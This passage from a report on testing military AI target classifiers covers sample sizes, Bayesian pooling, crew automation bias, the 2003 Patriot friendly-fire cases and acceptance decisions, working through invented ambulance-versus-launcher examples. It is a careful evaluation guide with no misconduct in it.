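Rarity also affects how many other objects a test needs. Suppose a classifier detects 95% of rocket launchers and raises a false alarm for 1% of other vehicles, and one vehicle in 1,000 is a launcher. Among 100,000 vehicles, it would flag 95 of the 100 launchers and 999 of the 99,900 other vehicles. Only 95 of its 1,094 alerts would be correct, a precision of about 9%.

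On a test set with equal numbers of launchers and other vehicles, the same classifier would have a precision of 99%. Testers need such a set to get enough launchers, but they have to recalculate precision for the proportion of launchers expected in the field.

To reach a precision of about 50% in the field, the system could flag no more than one in 1,000 of the other vehicles. Showing that with 95% confidence takes 2,995 independent vehicles without a false alarm (last row of the first table). Ordinary vehicles are much easier to find in those numbers than launchers. The test set still has to include, in realistic proportions, the aid convoys and farm trucks that the system is most likely to confuse with launchers. If testers fill it with empty roads and parked cars, the measured false-alarm rate will be lower than the rate in the field.

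### Pooling regions and borrowing from other tests

The simplest way to reduce the number of trials is to pool the regions. Testing each of eight symbols 60 times, with 12 encounters in each of the five regions, takes 480 trials instead of 2,360. If the classifier makes no mistakes, testers can claim at least 95% recall for each symbol, averaged over the regions. For any one symbol in any one region, they can claim only 78%, because they have just 12 encounters. The pooled figure describes each region only if recall is about the same everywhere, and the experiments on new scenes and new places give little reason to assume that.

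Pooling is riskier when regions contribute unequal numbers of images. Suppose four districts supply 240 crescent images each, and the classifier gets 952 of the 960 right. A fifth district supplies 40, of which the classifier gets only 20 right. Pooled recall is 972 out of 1,000, or 97.2%. If the images were treated as independent trials, this result would support a true recall of at least 96%, although the classifier misses half the crescents in the fifth district.

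Bayesian methods offer something between pooling and treating each region separately. Testers start with a prior, a range of plausible values for recall based on earlier evidence, and update it with the new results. In the simplest version, the prior acts like a number of extra images. If testers count the other districts' images at a reduced weight w, the estimate for the fifth district is

(952w + 20) ÷ (960w + 40)

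| Weight of the other districts' images | Number they count as | Estimated recall in the fifth district |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, the same as pooling | 960 | 97.2% |
| 10% | 96 | 84.7% |
| 1% | 9.6 | 59.5% |
| 0%, separate estimate | 0 | 50.0% |

Borrowing earlier evidence can save a lot of work when that evidence is relevant. If testers can count 20 earlier successes in full, they need only 39 new ones, rather than 59, to support 95% recall. If they count them at half weight, they need 49. But as the table shows, the number needed depends heavily on the weight, and a program under pressure to finish has a reason to choose a high one.

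A hierarchical model estimates the weight from the data. It assumes that the regions' recalls come from a common distribution and borrows more when the regions' results are similar. With five regions, though, it has only five results for estimating how much regions vary. The estimate for a region with only a handful of images will be close to the average of the others, and the estimate for a region with no images will be little more than that average.

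Defence statisticians have mostly developed these models for equipment that breaks down. Fronczyk, Dickinson and Freeman, in *Improving Reliability Estimates with Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, note that short tests, high requirements or few failures can leave little confidence in a result from one test phase. Dickinson, Freeman and colleagues, in *Statistical Methods for Combining Information*, make a similar case using the Army's Stryker family of armoured vehicles. Vehicles in one family can be expected to break down in similar ways because they share many parts. There is no comparable reason to expect a classifier to make similar errors in two regions with different buildings and vehicles.

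DOT&E's *Bayesian Methods* allows testers to shorten a test by using prior data, and recommends the approach when they expect no failures. The weight given to the prior should depend on its relevance. Testers must avoid priors so strong that the operational test can hardly change the answer, and should repeat the analysis with different assumptions. In the example above, repeating the analysis would produce the whole table instead of one convenient row. This guidance accompanied version 3.0 of a planning guidebook, and Manual 5000.100 cancelled version 3.1 in December 2024, so the advice is better evidence of what DOT&E's statisticians think than of what programs must do.

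The Department of Defense uses Bayesian methods less often than frequentist statistics, the family that includes the zero-failure rule, according to Sieck and Kolsti's *Bayesian Methods in Test and Evaluation* (2023). But interest in using Bayesian methods for AI continues. The agenda for the March 2026 *AI in Test & Evaluation Forum*, held by ITEA, a professional association of testers, listed a panel led by DOT&E's technical director that would discuss Bayesian models as a way to build confidence in AI performance.

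Recent work on AI evaluation gives limited support. In *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose a weak prior from public evaluation results, then updated it with at most 31 outcomes from a new benchmark. In a competition, their predictions had about 25% less error, on a standard measure, than a constant guess of 0.5, which is easy to beat. The method also predicts how a system will do on a benchmark as a whole, whereas testers who borrow data from other regions need to know whether the weakest region is much worse than the rest.

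### Adaptive sampling

Testers can also allocate their trials unevenly. They might start with ten images of each symbol in each region, 400 in all, then collect more wherever the classifier made mistakes or gave low confidence scores. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) recommends this approach for audits because random evaluation rarely detects harm to small groups. If one vehicle in 1,000 is an ambulance, a random sample needs about 59,000 vehicles to include 59 ambulances.

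The approach assumes that a weak region shows signs of trouble early. A combination with 80% recall has an 11% chance of producing no misses in the first ten images, and with five such combinations, the chance that at least one produces none is 43%. The testers would then send their remaining flights elsewhere. They can reduce the risk by reserving some later trials for combinations that looked fine, and by not relying on confidence scores alone, since a classifier can give wrong answers high scores in a new region.

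An uneven sample does not match the mix of objects in the field, so testers must reweight the results by each class's expected share in the field before estimating overall performance. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) applies the same correction to existing test cases.

Checking the results after every flight and stopping as soon as the score looks good enough passes too many weak systems, for the same reason that allowing repeated attempts does. Sequential methods avoid this by fixing the stopping rule in advance or by using limits that remain valid however often testers look. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for T&E Guidebook* (2025) includes sequential analysis among its statistical topics, and older guidance, DOT&E's *Scientific Test and Analysis Techniques*, asked programs to include sequential experiments in their test strategies. Sequential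 methods can save trials and give valid limits, but they don't help with a region that testers never sample.

### Deliberate search for failures

Testers who only want to know whether a serious weakness exists can go straight to the hardest cases, such as a faded crescent on a muddy ambulance door, seen at dusk from a steep angle. If the classifier misses 15 of 40 such images, the testers have found a problem for the developers to fix, after only a few days of testing. A random sample of 40 ambulances might have included no cases like these.

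Testers cannot estimate the miss rate in the field from this result, because the images were not chosen at random. They also cannot tell which condition caused the misses if mud, dusk and the steep angle always occurred together. For this reason DOT&E advises against operational tests that consist only of the most stressing cases. In its memo, DOT&E treats such searches mainly as developmental testing, where combinatorial designs can help.

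A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because it depends on people guessing where the classifier is weak, and they may not check regions that look easy to them. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) calculates an upper bound on the probability that the next case will show a type of failure that testers have not yet seen. The bound is designed to stay valid while testing continues. The paper checks the method on 1,000 simulated tests, each with 3,000 sessions drawn at random from 4,961 recorded ones, so that the true probability was known.

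That bound holds only if the test cases are drawn at random from the conditions of use, which a deliberate search does not do. It also weights failures by how often they occur. If red crescents appear in one image in 10,000 and the classifier misses all of them, those misses add only 0.01 percentage points to the probability of an unseen failure. Testers could therefore report a very low bound for a system that recognises no crescents.

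Testers do better to search for failures first and measure recall afterward. If they find that the classifier has trouble with crescents at dusk, they can collect new images of different ambulances at dusk, without choosing the hard ones, and estimate recall from those. They should leave the images from the search out of that estimate, because they picked them expecting the classifier to fail.

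## Testing the whole system with crews in realistic conditions

The sample sizes worked out so far are for testing an image classifier alone. In use, the classifier is part of a system that also includes a camera, a radio, a screen and an analyst who may be nine hours into a shift. An operational test covers the whole system, because the other parts can lose what the classifier finds or make up for what it misses.

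### From the test plan to the report

Suppose an operational test agency has two weeks to test the drone system from the invented river province, where a targeting cell reviews the software's flags. Under the Department of Defense's manual on AI testing, the plan must explain how the test data relate to the training data, which data are synthetic, which simulations the testers will use, and when developers will retrain the model, including any retraining during the test. If developers update the model on day six, the agency will have run two short tests of different models. Planners must also identify conditions that could push the system beyond its expected limits and decide which to test first.

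Ordinary crews should test the system with the drone, radio link and screens that their unit will have, and with the installed version of the model. A computer small enough for a drone may be too weak to run the model that did well in the laboratory, so developers may compress the model, for instance by storing its numbers with less precision, or convert it to run on a different chip. The manual requires testers to consider the effects of both changes. Compression might barely change the overall score yet make the model miss a faint crescent a few pixels wide, so testers should run the images of rare classes through the installed version again.

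The opposing force, played by other soldiers, should be free to move its launchers, hang nets and set out decoys as it likes, because a crew can learn to anticipate a fixed script. Role players act as civilians who drive farm trucks, carry hoes and load water containers. Ideally, some of them come from the region and can show the others how local families do these things. Some events need a deadline so that testers can see which checks the crew drops when time is short. For example, if a launcher will leave in four minutes, the crew has to choose between taking another look and nominating it as a target immediately.

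Rare events are the hardest part to stage. Testers might send an ambulance with a red crescent down the road, but a crew that expects one at ten o'clock will look for it. In real operations, they may have to notice one after a long, dull shift. In *Patriot Wars*, the US Army psychologist Hawley (2017) recalls Major General Michael Vane describing air defence crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." During a test, the crew therefore shouldn't know when a rare event will happen or how many to expect.

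This conflicts with the need for a large sample. At the ten ambulances a week on the province's list, a two-week test gives 20 encounters, but showing 95% recall takes at least 59. Tripling the rate would give enough encounters but teach the crew to expect ambulances. Testers can avoid the conflict by measuring the model on recorded images, where the rate doesn't affect its answers, and keeping live events rare to measure the crew.

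The manual requires testers to document unexpected outcomes. A good report describes each of these and gives the conditions in which it happened.

### Tracing an error to the sensor, model, display or person

To explain an error afterwards, testers need synchronised records of each vehicle's true identity and position, the raw video, the model's labels and scores, the operator's screen, and the operator's words and actions. If a crew failed to recognise eight of 20 ambulances, to take an invented example, testers could use these records to follow each missed ambulance through the system.

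| Question, asked in this order | If the answer is no, the first fault lies with | Ambulances |
|---|---|---|
| Can an expert see the crescent in the raw video? | Sensor, altitude or viewing angle | 2 |
| Did the installed model report it? | Model | 3 |
| Did the alert reach the screen in time to act on? | Data link or display | 1 |
| Did the operator notice the alert and act on it? | Person, training or workload | 2 |

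Testers can diagnose an error more confidently by replaying the recordings with one component changed. If the uncompressed model recognises an ambulance that the installed version missed, compression is the likely cause. If several other operators make the same mistake with the same screen, the screen probably needs to be redesigned.

The table records only the first fault. In the three model failures, the crescent was visible in the video, so the operator also had a chance to notice it. Testers should count these second chances separately, because they show how well the crew catches the model's errors.

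Testers find some faults too late to fix them properly. Hawley complains that the Pentagon leaves most substantive evaluation until just before the formal reviews, when the design is nearly complete. By then, it is easier to add a warning to the training course than to redesign a confusing screen. Programs could find such problems sooner by having typical operators try early prototypes.

### What the manual asks testers to measure about people

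The manual lists aspects of human-machine integration that testers must evaluate. The right-hand column shows one way to apply each to the drone system.

| Aspect in the manual | Possible measurement |
|---|---|
| Tasks of the system and its users | Record who checks for emblems, and whether they still do so when busy |
| Usability | Count the steps and seconds needed to reject a label |
| Accuracy, unintended tasks, response time and workload | Compare results with 5 and 50 vehicles in view |
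| Users' ability to predict and interpret the system | Pause the video and ask what the system will report next, including in fog |
| Confidence between user and system | Compare how often operators accept right and wrong labels |
| Reaction to unexpected behaviour | Freeze the picture and time how long the crew takes to notice |
| Instructions and resources | Give crews only the training and documents that units will get |

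The manual also calls for cognitive and physiological measurements of operators. Eye tracking, for example, can help distinguish an operator who never looked at the ambulance from one who looked and mistook it for a truck.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) acknowledges that models and measures for teams of people and autonomous systems are "not yet comprehensive or mature." The guidebook excludes decision aids that do not act physically, so it does not cover software that only flags vehicles for an analyst.

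### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated answer and discount evidence against it. An analyst may accept a system's label of "army truck" for an ambulance (an error of commission) or miss the ambulance because the system did not flag it (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject an automated answer that deserves trust.

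The most relevant recent experiment is in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated people of similar age from a nine-country survey. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where they could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the survey group in 9.0%.

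Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When the advice was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed it 8% of the time and the public 18%, after adjusting for differences between the groups. Cadets were also better at the task, answering 77% correctly in practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public. In Horowitz and Kahn's earlier experiment with 9,000 adults, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), people who did better in practice changed their answers less often. But adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap between cadets and the public.

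Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of trials and the public in 45%. These figures, which would make distrust a far bigger problem than overtrust, are probably too high. The analysis seems to include almost every trial with AI advice, even those where a cadet's first answer was already right and there was no reason to change it. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, the experiment should have produced about 524 such trials, and the analysis covers 516.

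Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials after reading that the adviser, human or AI, had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% after reading that testing was still under way. Crews who know that a system passed its tests may therefore be more willing to accept its later mistakes. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. This is a serious gap for emblems, because the most dangerous case may be an ambulance that the system gives no warning about.

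Other participants have been much easier to mislead than the cadets. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments, with 135 and 423 people according to the Houston Herald, in which participants had to distinguish enemy fighters from civilians in a simulation. Their first answers were right about 70% of the time, but after unreliable advice from a robot, their final answers were right only about 50% of the time, according to *Study*, a news item from the researchers' university, UC Merced. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because participants had seen pictures of children and of the aftermath of a drone strike, and said they took the decisions seriously. They may have been misled more easily because the images were ambiguous, while the cadets had a guide to check against.

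Screen design can also affect how many of the AI's errors people correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. If rejecting the label "army truck" takes four clicks and accepting it takes one, analysts may leave more ambulances mislabelled.

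Evidence from volunteers may overstate automation bias among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) identified nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that matched their work. Three of the nine did the same, and they found much weaker evidence of bias. This is a good reason to test with typical operators doing their own jobs. A crew's results may also not carry over to a new model. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) found that people's success at spotting false face recognition matches depended on which algorithm produced them.

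### When a wrong label makes the crew worse

The share of emblems that both the model and the crew miss is

model's miss rate × (1 − crew's catch rate)

where the catch rate is the share of the model's misses that the crew notices. Suppose the model misses 20% of emblems. If analysts see the missed images without any label, they recognise 70% of them, so 20% × 30%, or 6% of all emblems, should get through. But in the live test, the screen labels each of these vehicles "army truck", and the analysts' catch rate falls to 40%. Now 20% × 60%, or 12%, get through. Testers who measured the model and the people separately and then multiplied the results would have forecast half the true figure. (All these numbers are invented.)

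A better model may not help as much as expected. If developers cut the model's miss rate from 20% to 10%, but the crew's catch rate falls from 70% to 40% because people come to trust the model, the model and crew together still miss 6% of emblems. This could happen in practice. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

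The formula leaves out correct alerts that the crew dismisses. If analysts reject 5% of the alerts on the 80% of emblems that the model does recognise, another 4% of all emblems are missed, for a total of 16% in the live test. Testers also can't assume that analysts who recognise 70% of all emblems will recognise 70% of those the model misses, because an emblem such as a muddy crescent at dusk is likely to be hard for both.

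Estimating how often crews catch the model's errors requires many errors. If the model misses 20% of targets, 60 encounters would produce about 12 misses. A crew that catches 70% of misses on average has a 12% chance of catching six or fewer of the 12, and a crew that catches 40% has a 16% chance of catching seven or more, so 12 misses are too few to reliably distinguish the two crews. Testers can get more data by replaying recorded model errors to several crews, mixed with long stretches of ordinary video. Some crews should see the same video without the model's labels, to show whether the system helps.

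### The Patriot friendly-fire cases of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Patriot used criteria that people had programmed, not machine learning.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry into the first case. Early on 23 March, local time, a Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on its screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at the battery. The Tornado had just begun its descent, and its flight path met the Patriot computer's criteria for such a missile. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many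 anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The inquiry board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known Iraqi threat.

The crew had about one minute to decide and little to check the symbol against. It queried the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which should reply automatically to a friendly signal, and got no answer. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault the aircrew did not know about, most likely a power failure. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted IFF code, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider air picture.

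The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given little attention to false alarms. The crew fired in self-defence, within its rules of engagement, and killed both airmen. The board found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

According to Hawley, commanders then had batteries keep their launchers on standby, apparently to get a second look before any launch, but the computers stayed in automatic mode. Some time later, electromagnetic interference caused Patriot to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion level ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them, but the first available launcher fired automatically. The interceptor's seeker detected a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a missile. An Army board recommended reprimanding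 the officer for not stopping the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers that hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

In a summary of its review, the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. But the system's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, and in Iraq those nine missiles appeared among some 41,000 coalition sorties. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, about one per 20,000 sorties. Even so, they accounted for two of its 11 engagements, because even a low error rate makes a large share of a classifier's alerts false when real targets are rare.

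Patriot's operational testing was much simpler than the war in Iraq. DOT&E's assessment for 2004, *Phased Array Tracking Radar Interception on Target (PATRIOT)*, explains that testers had only one flight simulator for the newest version's initial operational test, so they could test only one battery at a time. In Iraq, about 60 Patriot units shared crowded airspace. DOT&E called for more simulators and for tests during joint exercises with many types of aircraft. The Army also acknowledged, in a briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some skills needed to follow all air traffic had atrophied.

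Better tests might not have been enough, because some warnings already existed. Boese reports in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* that Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in a March 2000 evaluation and engaged friendly forces in simulation in an April 2002 exercise. The Defense Science Board says the encrypted IFF mode had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled by the lack of resolve to fix it.

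Experts disagree about the deeper cause. Hawley stresses naive trust and poor crew preparation, whereas Ding (2024) blames a disconnect between Army users and software contractors during development, which he argues a better Army culture would not have fixed. The British findings partly support both explanations, since they include flaws in the programmed criteria and in the training. The Army later added similar incidents to its training, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that such mistakes still occurred in operational tests of software upgrades, particularly when events did not follow the script.

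People programmed Patriot's rules, so investigators could examine the criteria and explain why a descending Tornado met them. A learned classifier has no such list to examine or tighten. The Patriot case therefore can't show how training data, background shortcuts or unfamiliar images affect a classifier, but it is still relevant to how crews use one. Those crews may also have a minute to decide, no independent source to check, and training to trust the machine.

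It also does not show that crews should overrule automation more often. Kahn and colleagues recount that in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner and shot the plane down. Hawley himself accepts that people need a high level of automation to cope with a large missile attack.

### What a range leaves out, and how simulation can help

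Test ranges also lack the families and aid convoys that a crew could mistake for targets, because safety rules keep bystanders away from live weapons. According to DOT&E's assessment, the Army fired two Patriot interceptors at a single target missile in a March 2004 flight test at White Sands in New Mexico, and the first destroyed it. The test was good evidence that an interceptor could hit its target, but not that a crew could pick out the right target among hundreds of aircraft.

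Civilian role players can't fill a range with the traffic of a real town, and they know they are in a test. Crews who train on the range know its roads and buildings, and developers may have collected images there. A two-week test can't include a change of season or show how alert a crew will be after four months of false alarms.

Testers can fill some of these gaps with live, virtual and constructive (LVC) testing, which the manual expects them to use. Live means real people with real equipment, virtual means real people with simulated equipment, and constructive means simulated people and equipment controlled by software. A crew could fly a real drone over an empty range while a simulator adds a village and 400 vehicles to its screens. Testers could simulate shelling beside a hospital without endangering anyone, cut the data link at the worst moment, and repeat the scene with ten crews.

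Before relying on such results, testers have to validate the simulation by checking that it matches reality closely enough for the purpose. According to the manual, they should concentrate on how faithfully the simulation represents the system's performance and the environment, and track changes in the simulation's hardware and software. If the simulator adds vehicles to the video, the model is classifying synthetic images, and testers must check their realism as with any other synthetic test data. They should also compare the simulated traffic with recordings from the region, since a simulator in which only fighters drive at night would make a poor classifier look good.

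Simulated equipment needs realistic faults too. A Patriot simulation in which every friendly aircraft answered the IFF query would have left out the failure that contributed to the Tornado's loss. Testers should take the rates of silent transponders, dropped video and late alerts from field measurements, and also try worse rates.

Crews may take more risks in a simulator because they know that nobody can die, so testers need to check separately whether crews behave the same way in the air. They can have the same crews work through matching scenes in both settings, then compare response times and the share of the model's errors that crews catch. If crews catch 70% of the errors in the simulator but only 50% in the air, testers can't use the simulator figure in their report, although the simulator may still help designers choose between two screens.

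## Deciding whether to accept the system, and on what limits

After the crews finish, the test agency reports to the official who decides on acceptance. Suppose the agency reports that the river province's drone system achieved an overall recall of 94%, against a requirement of 90%. The official can't tell from that figure whether the targeting cell can safely use the system at night or in a district the testers never visited.

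### What the deciding official needs

| Evidence | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Results by class and region | Recall and false alarms for each listed item, with the number of independent encounters |
| Untested conditions | Every important combination of marking, light, weather and district with few or no examples |
| Known failures | Each serious error, its likely cause, and whether anyone has retested the repair |
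| Crew results | How often crews caught the model's errors, rejected correct alerts, and did better without the system |
| Monitoring plan | Who will check the fielded system, what result would make them stop using it, and how |

The Department of Defense's manual on AI testing requires the test strategy to include a monitoring plan and model cards, which are short documents on a model's capabilities, limitations and measured performance. For the final report, though, the manual only refers testers to the general rules for all systems and for software. A program that wants the deciding official to see results for each class should therefore ask for them when it plans the test.

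Untested conditions are easy to overlook because they produce no results. If the test included no ambulances in snow, the results may have no row for them. Testers can prevent this by marking each item on the list they wrote before the test as passed, failed, tested too little or not tested. They should also say which version of the model produced each result, in case the developers have retrained it since.

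### Four possible decisions

| Decision | When it makes sense | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Accept without limits | Good evidence for every listed item wherever units will go | Crews trust the system equally in places that resemble the test and places that don't |
| Accept for named places and uses | Good evidence for part of the mission | Units gradually ignore the limits |
| Delay | More testing or retraining could soon close a serious gap | Units go without the system, or use something worse |
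| Field urgently with known gaps | Waiting would probably cost more lives than the gaps | The emergency ends but the exception stays |

Limits work best when the system can enforce them. A warning to "use caution in unfamiliar terrain" leaves each crew to decide what is unfamiliar. A limit to daylight, the colour camera and two named districts is clearer, and the software can withhold nominations whenever the drone is operating outside those conditions. An expiry date also helps, because someone must review the evidence again before the unit can keep using the system.

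Crews also need to know what the official accepted. The West Point experiment suggests that a unit told only that the system "passed" may trust it on items the testers could not check.

### A worked decision

Suppose the program requires 90% recall and the test in the river province produced the invented results below. The last column gives the lowest rate that each result supports at 95% confidence if the encounters were independent.

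| Measure | Result | Observed rate | Rate supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| All objects on the list | 1,880 of 2,000 | 94% | 93% |
| Rocket launchers | 190 of 200 | 95% | 92% |
| Ambulances with a red crescent | 11 of 12 | 92% | 66% |
| Those ambulances in daylight | 10 of 10 | 100% | 74% |
| Those ambulances at dusk | 1 of 2 | 50% | 3% |
| Those ambulances at night | No encounters | None | None |
| Model errors that crews caught | 12 of 20 | 60% | 39% |

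The system passes overall, and would have passed with 93% even if it had missed all 12 ambulances. It missed one, at dusk, and labelled it "army truck". Its 92% on ambulances is also above the requirement, but that result would not be very surprising from a classifier that misses a third of them.

The official can estimate how many errors this uncertainty could mean in use. If ten ambulances pass by day each week, a 12-week deployment will include 120 daytime encounters. If the classifier misses one in 12 and crews catch 60% of its errors, about four ambulances will remain misclassified. If its recall is 66%, about 16 will. Later checks may stop some of these errors from leading to a strike, but the official has no good reason to accept the system without limits.

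A delay would let the testers film more ambulances. If the classifier missed no more than one in 46 new encounters, they could support a claim of at least 90% recall. But a classifier with a true recall of 92% has only an 11% chance of passing that test, and one with 97% has about a 60% chance. The official should therefore allow time for retraining as well as filming, or the delay may end with another failed test.

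Limiting the system to the test conditions doesn't solve the problem either, because recognising all ten ambulances in daylight supports a recall of only 74%. The official has to limit what units use the system for, so that no ambulance's safety depends on the classifier. Analysts could use it by day, in the tested districts, to count vehicles and look for launchers. Before anyone nominated a truck, an analyst would have to examine it in colour with the system's label hidden, and compare its route with those that medical services have notified. The system would make no nominations at night. This permission could last 60 days, while the testers collected more ambulance images.

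Now suppose rockets from the province kill three people a week in a nearby town, and commanders expect the system to prevent one of those deaths each week. A five-week delay would then mean five more deaths. That is a strong reason to field the launcher detector at once, but not to let the system nominate trucks, because trucks aren't firing the rockets. The official would still need to know how often the detector mistakes irrigation pipes for a launcher, since 50 pick-ups carrying pipes pass every day and a 2% error rate would produce one false detection a day.

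### Directive 3000.09 and legal review

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted in Associated Press, *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless it is one of the exempt types, which are mostly defensive. The officials need evidence from realistic tests that the weapon works as intended and that its designers have minimised failures that could lead to attacks on the wrong targets. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the senior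 review but not the legal review.

If the river province's classifier guided a munition that chose its own targets, those officials would need the row on ambulances far more than the overall figure. A classifier that only flags vehicles for a targeting cell doesn't attack anything, so it probably doesn't need the senior review, even if the cell approves nearly every flag within seconds. This boundary is open to dispute. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

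The directive may also have changed. President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, on 5 June 2026. According to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), the memorandum orders an update of the directive within 90 days, a deadline that passed on 3 September, and annual reviews after that. The article says the update might relax the rules for non-lethal or lower-risk uses. A program should check which version is in force before it relies on the 2023 text.

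Lawyers review a new weapon to determine whether using it would break international law. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires this review of the states that have joined the protocol, including Britain. The United States has not joined, but its own policy requires lawyers to review new weapons. One of the main questions is whether forces can direct the weapon at a military target when they use it as expected. Lawyers can answer this for a shell from its measured scatter, but for a learned classifier they need measured error rates on ambulances, farm trucks and whatever else it will encounter.

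Whether a system is lawful can depend on the limits on its use. A munition that confuses ambulances with army trucks might be lawful against warships far from land but unlawful in a town. If officials later extend its use from sea to land, or developers retrain the model, the lawyers' conclusion will rest on tests of a different use or a different model.

### What a contract can keep from the testers

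The manual requires program managers to make the developer's datasets, trained models and associated data rights available for testing. It also has test organisations advise on contracts so that they secure access to the model's trained parameters and training methods. But the manual binds only the department. A company has to hand over only what its contract or the law requires, so program managers who forget to ask for access before signing may have to pay for it later or test without it.

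| What testers lack | What they can't do |
|---|---|
| Training images | Find near-duplicates of test images, or learn which combinations are new to the model |
| The trained model | Run it on the drone's own computer, or replay a failure with one component changed |
| Training settings | Check whether another training run would produce a model with different errors |
| A fixed version | Know that the model they tested is the one in use |

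If the company sells only access to a model on its own servers, testers can still send it images and count its errors, such as how often it misreads a red crescent. This is very useful, but they will struggle to find out why the errors happen. They may also be unable to stop the company from changing the model between the test and the deployment. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) describes the choice between agency-directed and vendor-driven buying as a trade-off for federal agencies. Vendor-driven buying probably makes access harder to get, since the product and its terms exist before the testers arrive.

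Sellers may also want the contract to limit how a system is used. The Associated Press reports that the AI company Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be able to use it for any purpose it deemed lawful. Under the Pentagon's terms, only the law or Pentagon officials can limit use, so more depends on how those officials decide on acceptance.

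### How a faster route changes the testing

The Pentagon's middle tier of acquisition skips some of the usual steps to develop and field equipment quickly. The manual on AI testing applies to every acquisition route, so a classifier acquired this way still needs an operational test. But who checks the test plan differs, because the law that requires DOT&E to approve the test plans of major programs doesn't name the middle tier.

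As of February 2026, DOT&E's oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts, or about 14%, according to GAO figures in a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). Congress had given DOT&E $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. DOT&E's action officers, who assess individual programs, told GAO that the military departments could use the middle-tier route to avoid some required testing, but GAO did not report any program that had done so.

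For the other 95 or so efforts, the military department that wants the system also runs the tests, and no outside office approves the plan. The department may test the systems well, but if its testers skip testing at dusk because the schedule is tight, fewer people can object.

### Generative AI and the 30-day target

The manual doesn't cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, yet it tells planners to allow for "hallucinations", an error that people associate mostly with generative models. General rules on operational testing still apply, but they don't explain how to test a language model that ranks targets, how many times to repeat each question, or what to do when the answers differ.

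The Pentagon wants to adopt such models faster. Its AI strategy of 9 January 2026 sets a pace for working with vendors that would let the department deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) quotes the strategy as making this "a primary procurement criterion" for future models. The target concerns how quickly vendors can deliver and integrate a model, so it doesn't oblige a targeting cell to switch with every release. But the strategy also requires officials to report their deployment speed every month, which will give them a reason to switch.

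The strategy also lists test and evaluation among the possible "blockers" that the Barrier Removal Board considers each month. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, the team that does this work is in the office of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Since that office also oversees developmental testing, it can be responsible both for a test and for removing it. Under the manual, programs on DOT&E's oversight list had to ask DOT&E for exceptions, but they may now have another office to ask.

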